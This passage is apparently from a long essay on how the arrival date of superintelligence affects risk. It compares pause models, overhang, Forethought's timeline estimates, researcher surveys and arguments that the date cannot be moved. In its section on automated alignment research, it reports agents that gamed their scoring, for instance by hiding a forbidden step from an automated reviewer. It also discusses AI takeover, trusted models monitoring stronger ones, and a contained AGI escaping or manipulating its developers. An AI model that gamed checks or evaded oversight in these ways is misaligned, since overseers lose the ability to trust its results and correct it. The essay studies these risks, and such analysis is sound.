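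His scenario begins with the Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project judges that at full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Three-quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance is a hazard of 1.386. If a lab stops developing stronger models for a short time and then resumes the same path, each month of the pause removes approximately

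*mA* − *w*

A month's delay reduces the total hazard by *mA* − *w*, where *A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard from running the current model for another month. At the start, with the usual 5% of computing power on safety research, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It shrinks over time because less hazard is still ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. After about month 16 it is negative, so pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

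The allowed delay in Gan's scenario is 12 months, the time a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Suppose the lab uses all 12 months for one pause and moves its computing power for capability research to safety research. Starting the pause immediately reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Under Gan's formulas, the chance would be about 31% if the pause began in month 12 and 50% if it began in month 15. A later pause helps less because the lab has already taken some of the risks that the safety research could have reduced, and because it must run a much more dangerous model for a year.

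He then tests the two strongest reasons for waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and early lessons may stop applying as models change.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
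| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to start the pause makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. Starting too early does little harm in these cases, while starting very late can do much more, so a lab that is unsure which row applies to it should lean towards an early pause.

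### Limits on danger and delay

Gan's larger question is whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to keep every stage of development within 12 months of its full-speed date. His ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month, or a little under 5%, shared among three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17 months with all the lab's computing power. The lab has 30 months, 18 for development and 12 of delay, so no policy can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

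Gan proposes a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, so the lab then needs an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can devote the rest to safety. At 69% productivity, the total chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive no AI services from the lab until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

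A lab that waits for better research opportunities may also exceed the danger ceiling before its pause begins. The best starting month in the last row of the table above was 9.2, but with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the danger below the ceiling throughout. Knowledge from earlier pauses fades too much to protect against the final models, and later pauses start after the lab has exceeded the ceiling. With the stricter ceiling of 0.049, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough, whenever it begins.

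The argument for slowing down early depends on safety research achieving something. If it achieves nothing, a slower lab spends longer running dangerous models. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the lab do its research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end. A full stop is harder to judge because unused computing power builds up during it.

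Gan's results depend partly on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a system of government safety checks would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan represents those checks as a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same fall. Because this builds the value of an early year into the model, the results aren't evidence that an early year is valuable. They do show how much of that value the lab would lose by waiting, which is more useful for choosing a date.

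### How far the two models disagree

Bostrom's slogan seems to recommend the opposite of Gan's early pause because the two measure time from different points. Gan starts counting when AI can already do all of a leading company's coding, which may be only a year or two before superintelligence. In Bostrom's model, that moment would come near the end of Phase 1 or at the beginning of Phase 2. If only one year of delay is available, neither result favours using it long before then, when researchers would have only much weaker models to study. Gan does not model that earlier period.

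Bostrom and Gan disagree about what to do next, and much depends on how much AGI speeds up safety research. Once AGI arrives in Bostrom's scenario, risk falls by 70% a year instead of 5%. In continuous terms, research becomes about 23 times as productive, whereas Gan's table allows only for a tripling. A jump as large as Bostrom's would strengthen the case for saving the pause until AGI exists. But if knowledge doesn't fade, Gan's early pause brings the risk down to 15%, so even perfect research later could lower it by at most another 15 percentage points, and the lab would have to survive until then.

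The other disagreement is about whether people can safely keep the finished system. If strong security and monitoring can contain an AGI for a year, Bostrom's late pause is attractive because researchers can study the actual system. If a contained AGI could escape or manipulate its developers, they should pause with a weaker system, even though they would learn more slowly. Developers could also pause briefly at several levels of capability, using each pause to test whether earlier lessons still hold, and end the series if the next model looked too dangerous to keep.

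### Automated alignment researchers

Bostrom's burst relies partly on AI systems doing safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether current systems can do a limited version of this. Two of the three work with Anthropic, whose models they used. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, they asked five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a training method that would reduce it in a small language model.

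The agents first read a shared survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. They could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five safety tests and gave no credit unless the model improved on all of them. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers also kept one more safety test secret to check whether the improvements were real.

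For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's result on the secret test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the bad behaviour in long simulated conversations. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, far fewer than a superintelligence would probably have.

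Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea for every failure, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

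The comparison was unequal because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead could be luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. That division of labour alone could make a late pause more productive. In Soares's terms, the agents are very good at parallel work, but the experiment does not show that they could do the serial work of finding new concepts, which may be what limits progress.

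### Work that nobody can check

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests could measure. This made the agents' work much easier to judge than, for example, research into how people can supervise a system that understands a subject better than they do. Even on these problems, the improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized for only one test.

The researchers also found and excluded cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, wrote training data to imitate a test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That is a low rate for research with clear rules and a secret test to catch false improvements. People might miss the same behaviour in a field where they don't know what a correct answer looks like, and one false result could mislead researchers who build on it.

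*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if the agents never try to sabotage it. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so people and agents may miss the same systematic errors. Developers would then be confident that the next system was aligned when it wasn't. That is worse than finding no solution, since developers who know they have failed can extend the pause. Undetected errors would also lead developers who follow Bostrom's testing rule to launch too soon, for example if they believe that automated research has reduced the risk to 10% when it is really 30%.

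Better checking could reduce this danger. Developers could plant known errors in a body of research and measure how many the reviewers find, or have separate teams reach a result by different methods. Both take time and skilled people, so the burst may be slower than the agents' speed suggests. The need for checking is also a reason to begin automated alignment research before AGI exists, while people can still follow most of the work and learn which kinds of mistakes they tend to miss.

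The same agents could also make AI more capable. Chen and colleagues' procedure, which proposes a method, trains a model and keeps whatever raises the score, would work just as well with tests of coding ability. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, the final model does capability research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder. In his full-speed scenario, labs spend half their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and AI moves through the upper half of its capability range in the last three months. At the productivity he assumes, three months is barely enough to halve the danger once, even if every chip is devoted to safety. Unless AI speeds up safety research far more than Gan assumes, a late burst of safety research will help only if developers stop making the system more capable in the meantime.

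## What else changes when the date moves

A later date gives safety researchers more time, but it also changes which chips and designs developers use, who leads the field, and how well other institutions are prepared. Some of these changes are reasons to prefer an earlier date.

An argument about late superintelligence may hold for one cause of delay and fail for another. Superintelligence might arrive in 2045 because it was hard to build, or because governments held it back for years after developers could have built it. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader drew a similar distinction between two ten-year timelines. Developers might work on AGI continuously and need ten years, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once, with a decade's worth of better chips that nobody has yet used for this purpose.

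### Altman's case for an early start

Overhang is unused hardware or algorithmic progress that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump afterwards. It is central to an argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which chief executive Sam Altman published in February 2023. Altman wrote that AGI could come early or late, with a slow or fast takeoff. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was an early arrival with a slow takeoff.

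A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt to powerful systems and to learn by experiment how to make them safe. Altman thought an early date made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be less overhang, meaning spare computing power available to scale up a new system. If the first AGI needs nearly all the chips its developers can get, they cannot quickly build a much larger one. If developers pause for ten years before building it, the same system might run on a small cluster of machines. They could then quickly expand it many times over, and small groups could build their own.

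Hurrying helps only if it slows takeoff enough to make up for the time lost beforehand. If takeoff were equally slow either way, a later date would be better, because people would have the same time during takeoff and more time before it.

One supporter of hurrying imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhang matters a lot and alignment is easier, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over the two worlds, hurrying raises it from 3% to 25%. But nearly all of that gain comes from assuming that hurrying helps so much in the second world, which is the point in dispute. If hurrying cut the chance from 10% to zero in the first world and raised it from 50% to 55% in the second, the average would fall from 30% to 27.5%.

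Several readers on LessWrong doubted Altman's motives. One suspected that he was justifying what he wanted to do anyway, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Another asked why someone worried about overhang would later raise money to make more AI chips. These are fair questions about Altman, but the argument could still be right.

Readers also disagreed about what counts as overhang. On one definition, it exists whenever a new algorithm could produce transformative AI before developers have bought all the computing power they could. An early AGI might then arrive with a large overhang, because companies could still buy many more chips. Altman's argument is therefore strongest when companies are already spending close to their limit.

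### The jump after a two-year halt

We can roughly estimate how much progress in hardware and algorithms could build up during a halt. Gan assumes that the computing power available to a leading developer quadruples every year. A common middle estimate is that better algorithms also triple what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power each year. If both hold, effective computing power, which combines the two, normally grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years.

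Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years and then lift the ban. The size of the jump that follows depends on what else stops during the ban. Even if companies buy no extra chips, they might replace their old ones with chips twice as fast when the ban ends. The last column shows how far behind schedule developers remain after the jump.

| During the ban | Jump afterwards | Delay that remains |
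|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research continue | 144-fold | none |
| Research continues, purchases stop | 18-fold | 10 months |
| Purchases continue, research stops | 16-fold | 11 months |
| Research and purchases both stop | 2-fold | 21 months |

In the first row, developers reach the same level on about the same date as they would have without a ban, but they skip the intermediate models that safety researchers could have studied. The ban gives researchers two more years with the old models, which has some value, but it could easily do more harm than good. If algorithm research stops as well, the jump is 16-fold instead of 144-fold, and nearly half of the delay remains.

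The real jumps would probably be smaller. A large training run takes months, many ideas for better algorithms need large experiments to test them, and companies have less reason to buy chips they may not use. Governments could also end the ban gradually by raising the limit on training runs in steps, which could keep the whole delay and avoid the jump. The greater danger is that the ban collapses suddenly, for instance because one country breaks a treaty and the others rush to follow.

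Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a ban that covers only training, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also covers chips. Such an agreement may be practical because advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, while algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Altman himself suggests in his post that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power for new models grows.

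### Why a naturally late date may bring a slower takeoff

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note for feedback, the research group Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. The note links later dates with slower takeoff, which seems to be the opposite of Altman's view.

Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software improvements take effect fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first. If they alone are enough to produce superintelligence, it is likely to come early and suddenly; otherwise, progress has to wait for chips and factories. Second, and more generally, when each improvement is difficult, expensive or slow, AI takes longer both to reach human level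 and to go beyond it.

Both reasons depend on a late date being a sign that AI is hard to build. A treaty that moved the date from 2027 to 2045 would not make any improvement harder, and it might create the overhang that Altman fears. So Forethought and Altman can both be right. Takeoff is probably slower if the date is late because the technology is difficult, and may be faster if governments delay a technology that is nearly ready.

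Forethought expects a slower takeoff to lower the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, protect important computer systems and help with alignment research. This may work if the newest model is only slightly stronger than the last trusted one, but a trusted model may be unable to interpret what a far stronger one is doing. A slower takeoff also gives governments more warning and more time to use AI labour that people still control, although it gives more companies and countries time to build their own powerful systems.

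### Models that learn from human text

A later superintelligence could be more dangerous because it is more likely to be built by a different method. Today's leading models first learn by predicting human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. Forethought thinks this may make it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. It says a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would know much less about human goals.

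However, a model can understand human values without adopting them. Developers also train their models further by rewarding success at tasks, and the more they do this, the less the original human text may shape a model's goals. The current method can change even in the near term, as OpenAI's switch to a design that reasons less in readable text has shown. A later method could also be safer, particularly if developers had time to choose one that people can inspect.

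Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence built with current methods would carry a transition risk of 30%, and one built with a later method 50%. Suppose also that the chance that the field has switched to the later method is 10% in 2027 and 60% in 2045. The average risk is then 32% for 2027 and 42% for 2045, before counting any safety research in between. To make up the difference, research would have to cut the later risk by about a quarter, or only 1.5% a year over 18 years. But if lessons about the old method did not apply to the new one, only research after the switch would count, and there might be very little of it.

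Forethought says the most convincing reason to expect less takeover risk if superintelligence arrives early is that current models may be safe. It still thinks the risk is quite likely lower with a later arrival, because of slower takeoff, greater knowledge and more spending on safety.

### Who would be in the lead

Altman also preferred an early date because it might make coordination easier. When he wrote, the leading developers were a handful of Western companies, and most of them acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. More companies might catch up later, and some might be less cautious. But fear of a competitor can make even a few cautious companies hurry, so having few developers helps only if they use the opportunity to coordinate.

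Forethought expects an American company to be first if AI automates AI research by 2027. If this happens around 2035 instead, it sees a substantial chance that China will lead, especially if China can make its own advanced chips. For 2045, it considers the two countries about equally likely to lead, though China might have an advantage because a later takeoff may depend more on building factories quickly.

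Mia and Will, who wrote the note, count Chinese leadership as a serious loss, mainly because they think it is more likely than American leadership to end in extreme concentration of power, where fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. Mia first estimates the chance that one country gains a lead so large that no rival can stop it. For superintelligence arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045, she puts this chance at 10%, 30% and 50% for China, and at 85%, 55% and 35% for the United States. She then guesses that a Chinese lead would produce extreme concentration of power half the time, and that an American lead would do so 22% of the time in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045.

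| Risk of extreme concentration of power | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a Chinese lead | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Through an American lead | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

For 2027, nearly four-fifths of the risk comes from the United States. The total for 2045 is highest only because Mia keeps the Chinese risk at 50% for every date while the American risk falls by two-thirds. She expects slower takeoff and better preparation to protect against a coup in America, but doesn't explain why they wouldn't also reduce the risk in China. If the Chinese risk fell in the same proportion, the totals would be about 24%, 12% and 10%, and the latest date would look safest.

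Forecasts of how either country will be governed in 2045 are also very uncertain. And the estimates assume that the two countries race. *Plan A* has them delay superintelligence together, so a later date need not give either a decisive lead. The worry that an authoritarian state could control superintelligence is still reasonable, but it is a stronger reason against a delay by the United States alone than against one that binds both countries.

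People who work on AI safety today would probably also lose influence. Many of them work at or with leading AI companies, which have a fair chance of using their proposals. Forethought expects these people to have less access to a government project, and even less to one in China.

### More experienced institutions and more dangerous years

By 2035 or 2045, governments and companies would have had many years to get used to AI at roughly the level of early 2026. Officials might use it to make better decisions, and researchers would have had 8 to 18 more years to work on problems ranging from computer security to the design of institutions. Legislators often respond to problems instead of anticipating them, so they may need to see powerful systems in use before they can regulate them well. In his post, Altman makes a similar case for releasing AI gradually, so that people can learn what they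 want from it while the stakes are still low.

Wider use also has downsides. AI can spread misinformation as well as help people to reason, and it could help more people to make biological weapons even as it improves defences against them. A misaligned superintelligence would also have more to take over in a society that already relied on AI for its army, factories and public services. Forethought weakly expects the benefits to outweigh the downsides.

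The years before superintelligence may also carry unusually high state risk from engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Forethought doubts that the danger of war rises steadily as takeoff slows. The danger might be greatest at intermediate speeds, because a very fast takeoff may give one country a decisive lead before its rival notices, and a very slow one gives the two countries time to negotiate.

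Mia puts the chance of avoiding all such catastrophes over the next century or so at 97% for the 2027 date, 96% for 2035 and 95% for 2045. Will's figures are 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%. Moving the date from 2027 to 2045 therefore lowers the chance by two or three percentage points, or between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year. That is close to the background risk of 0.1% in the launch model, although Mia's and Will's figures also cover disasters that humanity would survive in a worse condition. If their estimates are roughly right, state risk is a minor reason to hurry.

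### How good the future would be without a takeover

Most comparisons of early and late dates cover only the likelihood of a catastrophe. Mia and Will also estimate how much the future would be worth if people avoided an AI takeover. They assume nearly all of the expected value lies in reaching one of the best possible futures, which requires several things to go right. Each probability below assumes success in the rows above it. The last row is the product of the four probabilities, and a value of 1 would mean a near-best future was certain.

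| Chance of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
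| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Values are "good enough" if people who reflected on them well would arrive at the best values. Will sets a much higher bar for this than Mia, which explains most of the gap between their totals. Reflection might fail if people fix their values too early or if AI-made propaganda corrupts them. Bargaining might fail if groups with different values threaten one another instead of reaching a deal that would suit both sides.

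Both authors prefer the middle date because it avoids some problems of the early and late ones. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, takeoff is likely to be fast, which makes coups easier and gives people little time to decide which values a superintelligence should serve. If it arrives in 2045, China is more likely to lead, and Mia in particular worries more about AI changing people's values in ways they would not endorse. Both think an open society is good for reflection, and Mia thinks one is more likely with the middle date.

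Forethought names power concentration as the main drawback of early dates and authoritarian governments' influence as the main drawback of late ones. In the table, though, the first row changes fairly little from date to date, and most of the middle date's advantage comes from the two rows on values and reflection. Those two rows include some of the worry about power, since power might end up with a hundred people instead of 20. But Forethought describes its numbers for them as illegible guesses, so the ranking depends mainly on the least certain part of the estimate.

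Mia would only have to lower the last of her four chances for 2035 from 55% to 42% for the 2027 date to be equally good. Her figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, though this does not change the order. The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the earliest date first. They initially expected later dates to be better, and changed their minds largely because of China. They think the specific numbers matter less than the general point that the value of a future without takeover may also depend on the date.

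That point can change which date looks best overall. To compare dates, we can multiply each date's value by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If takeover risk is 50% in 2027, then on Mia's four factors 2045 is better only if the risk has fallen below about 33% by then, a fall of about 2.3% a year. If the risk in 2027 is only 20%, 2045 is worse even with no takeover risk. On Will's figures, 2045 is better if the risk falls from 50% to below 48%, or from 20% to below 17%. People who are very worried about takeover therefore have more reason to favour a late date than people who worry mainly about what humans will do with a superintelligence that obeys them.

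Forethought drew up these estimates to help people decide which dates to prepare for, and its advice varies with what they can offer. Experienced safety researchers may do the most good by preparing for an early date, when few others will be ready. By Forethought's figures, this is justified only if they can reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case. It advises donors to prepare for 2035, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, to prepare for 2045, since humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then.

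### Forecasts of the total effect

A few forecasters have estimated how existential risk depends on the arrival date, taking every effect into account. In the online exercise *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), the person who opened the discussion gave these figures for AGI.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
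| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The forecaster's estimate of the risk falls slowly with each later period, by ten percentage points between the late 2020s and about 2050, or a little over 0.4 points a year. That is less than half the yearly gain that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* attributes to alignment research alone. The forecaster thought that more time would help technical research and probably bring more warning signs, but might also leave less cautious developers in the lead. They concluded that timing mattered a fair bit but not overwhelmingly. This is one person's judgement, and it predates most of the models and evidence now available.

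The exercise led to a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). In November 2025 the site displayed risks of 50% for arrival between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. This is a much steeper fall, and almost all of it comes before the middle of the century. But the site showed these numbers under the heading "My Prediction", with no count of forecasters, so they may not be the community's forecast, and the 50% may be a default setting. They deserve very little weight. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to reward, because nobody would be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it correctly.

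Even good forecasts of this kind would not settle whether to delay AGI, because they estimate the risk in worlds where it happens to arrive late, including those where it was hard to build. Such worlds may be safer partly because takeoff is slower in them, and a deliberate delay might not slow takeoff.

### The speed that AI researchers prefer

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked more directly about changing the speed of progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a slower developer would fall behind its rivals.

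The answers were close to evenly divided. Thirty-five percent wanted slower progress (5% much slower, 30% somewhat slower), 39% wanted faster progress (23% somewhat faster, 16% much faster), and 27% preferred the current speed. Four in five chose either the current speed or one only somewhat slower or faster. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, so many researchers evidently wanted more safety work without wanting slower progress.

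The question is a better test of a deliberate change in timing than the forecasts are, but it covers only five years and does not mention superintelligence. Someone could want faster progress for its medical benefits and still want a long delay before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from about 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. If they thought an earlier arrival was much more dangerous, that probability should have risen.

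The next survey, taken in December 2024, showed the opposite pattern. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date moved earlier again, to 2042, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. Two changes in opposite directions are weak evidence of how researchers connect timing with risk, since much else happened in AI during those years. Only about 10% of those invited to the later survey replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

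More recent polls suggest considerable support for slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, in which almost 40% of 103 AI researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This may be the same survey with two answers added together. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on the 40% is nearly ten points either way, so the result is compatible with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the American public also wants to slow AI development, though not stop it.

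## The claim that the date cannot be moved

Many AI researchers and much of the American public would like AI to develop more slowly. Some people think these wishes are irrelevant because nobody can change when superintelligence arrives. That is not the same as saying the date matters little. Nobody can postpone an earthquake, but it matters a great deal whether it strikes before or after people have reinforced their houses. Someone who believes the date is fixed has more reason to speed up safety research, because they can't hope for extra years.

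People who say the date cannot be moved may mean that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, that humanity develops technologies in a fixed order, or that no realistic policy could change the arrival date by more than a few months. Delay would be useless only if the last claim were true. If transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, a three-year delay lowers it to about 36%, even if superintelligence is inevitable.

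### The determinist argument

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, have made the case for inevitability at some length. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has five premises:

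1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and people do not choose which depends on which. Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and it matters little who.
3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions, because often only one solution is efficient.
4. If a technology gives its users quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
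5. AI that fully replaces human workers would give such advantages, because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now. Their argument is about the automation of work, but if it were sound, it would also apply to superintelligence, because AI that could do every job could also do AI research.

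None of the five premises gives a date. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers would delay technological development, and that people may be able to postpone a technology or regulate its use even if they cannot give it up. They also hope to bring the date forward, since they expect full automation to produce medical cures and great wealth. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If a startup can make automation arrive sooner, the date is not fixed. Delay is possible too, though it is harder because one company can speed up alone and slowing down usually takes many.

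### What simultaneous inventions show

Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 examples of multiple discovery and noticed that scholars had independently discovered the pattern itself many times.

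A list of examples doesn't show how common simultaneous discovery is. (Roughly) Daily also reports tentative estimates by the economist Matt Clancy, who puts the rate of simultaneous discovery in science at around 2% to 3%, and the chance that somebody will reinvent a given invention within ten years at perhaps 8%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Merton's view that discoveries made only once are the exceptions. They may be too low, because people have little reason to work on a problem once they know somebody else has solved it. Clancy also finds, in *How common is independent discovery?*, that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. Advanced AI is one of those, so Mechanize's founders are probably right that no single researcher or company is essential to it.

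Simultaneous discovery shows only what happens when one inventor drops out. If Bell had given up, Gray would have patented the telephone. But we can't infer that the telephone would still have appeared in 1876 if the American government had forbidden both men to work on it. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one company cannot delay AI for long by quitting, but poor evidence about whether an agreement covering every company could.

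It is also weak evidence about exact dates. Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. They cite OpenAI's training of GPT-4 only two years later as an example of how quickly invention follows. But two years is a long time for safety research, twice as long as the pause that made such a difference in Gan's model.

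Sometimes the gap is much longer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. The example is a limited guide to AI, which already attracts enormous investment, but it shows that a technology can be possible and extremely valuable for a decade without anyone developing it.

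Evidence from isolated civilizations supports a fixed order of technologies but counts against fixed dates. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies when they met in 1519. Kevin Kelly similarly argues on his blog, The Technium, that technologies on different continents appeared in a set order. But writing appeared in Mesoamerica some two thousand years or more after it appeared in Mesopotamia.

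Kelly also says that some measurable trends do not waver even when people try to shift them, and cites Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. If AI progress followed a trend like that, a policy to slow it might achieve nothing. But chipmakers planned and spent heavily to keep Moore's law going, and no government tried to stop them. A trend that continues through recessions and changes in management might still end under a limit on how many chips anyone can buy.

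### Competition as the driving force

Barnett and colleagues rely on incentives as well as physics. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account of how incentives could make technology behave as if it were determined, through a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. People and governments choose which technologies to use, but a country that turns down a useful one becomes poorer or weaker than its rivals, and must then copy them or risk defeat. Over a long enough period, most of the countries that remain use the technology. The course of technology can therefore look close to determined across the whole world over a century, even though a study of one laboratory or one law would show people making choices.

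Competition can take a long time to force a country to adopt new technology. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade from the 1630s, and for two centuries the country did without much of the technology that Europe was developing. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built railways, factories and a modern navy within a few decades. The delay was far longer than anyone proposes for superintelligence.

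The pressure to adopt technology also varies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of world politics affects how strongly states compete, and that competition makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other states. They study how countries adopt technologies that mostly come from abroad, which differs from inventing something first. Still, if rivalry makes governments hurry, they should be able to slow down when it eases.

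Dafoe's mechanism also depends on the technology helping whoever adopts it. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, including the people who built it, so no country would gain an advantage from having one. Grace goes further and says that people who understood a kind of AI to be that dangerous would have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine. Companies might still build it by mistake, or because their leaders disagree about the danger or care more about a chance of scientific glory than about the risk. Those are serious possibilities, but they concern what people believe, which can change faster than physical constraints.

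### Technologies that people held back

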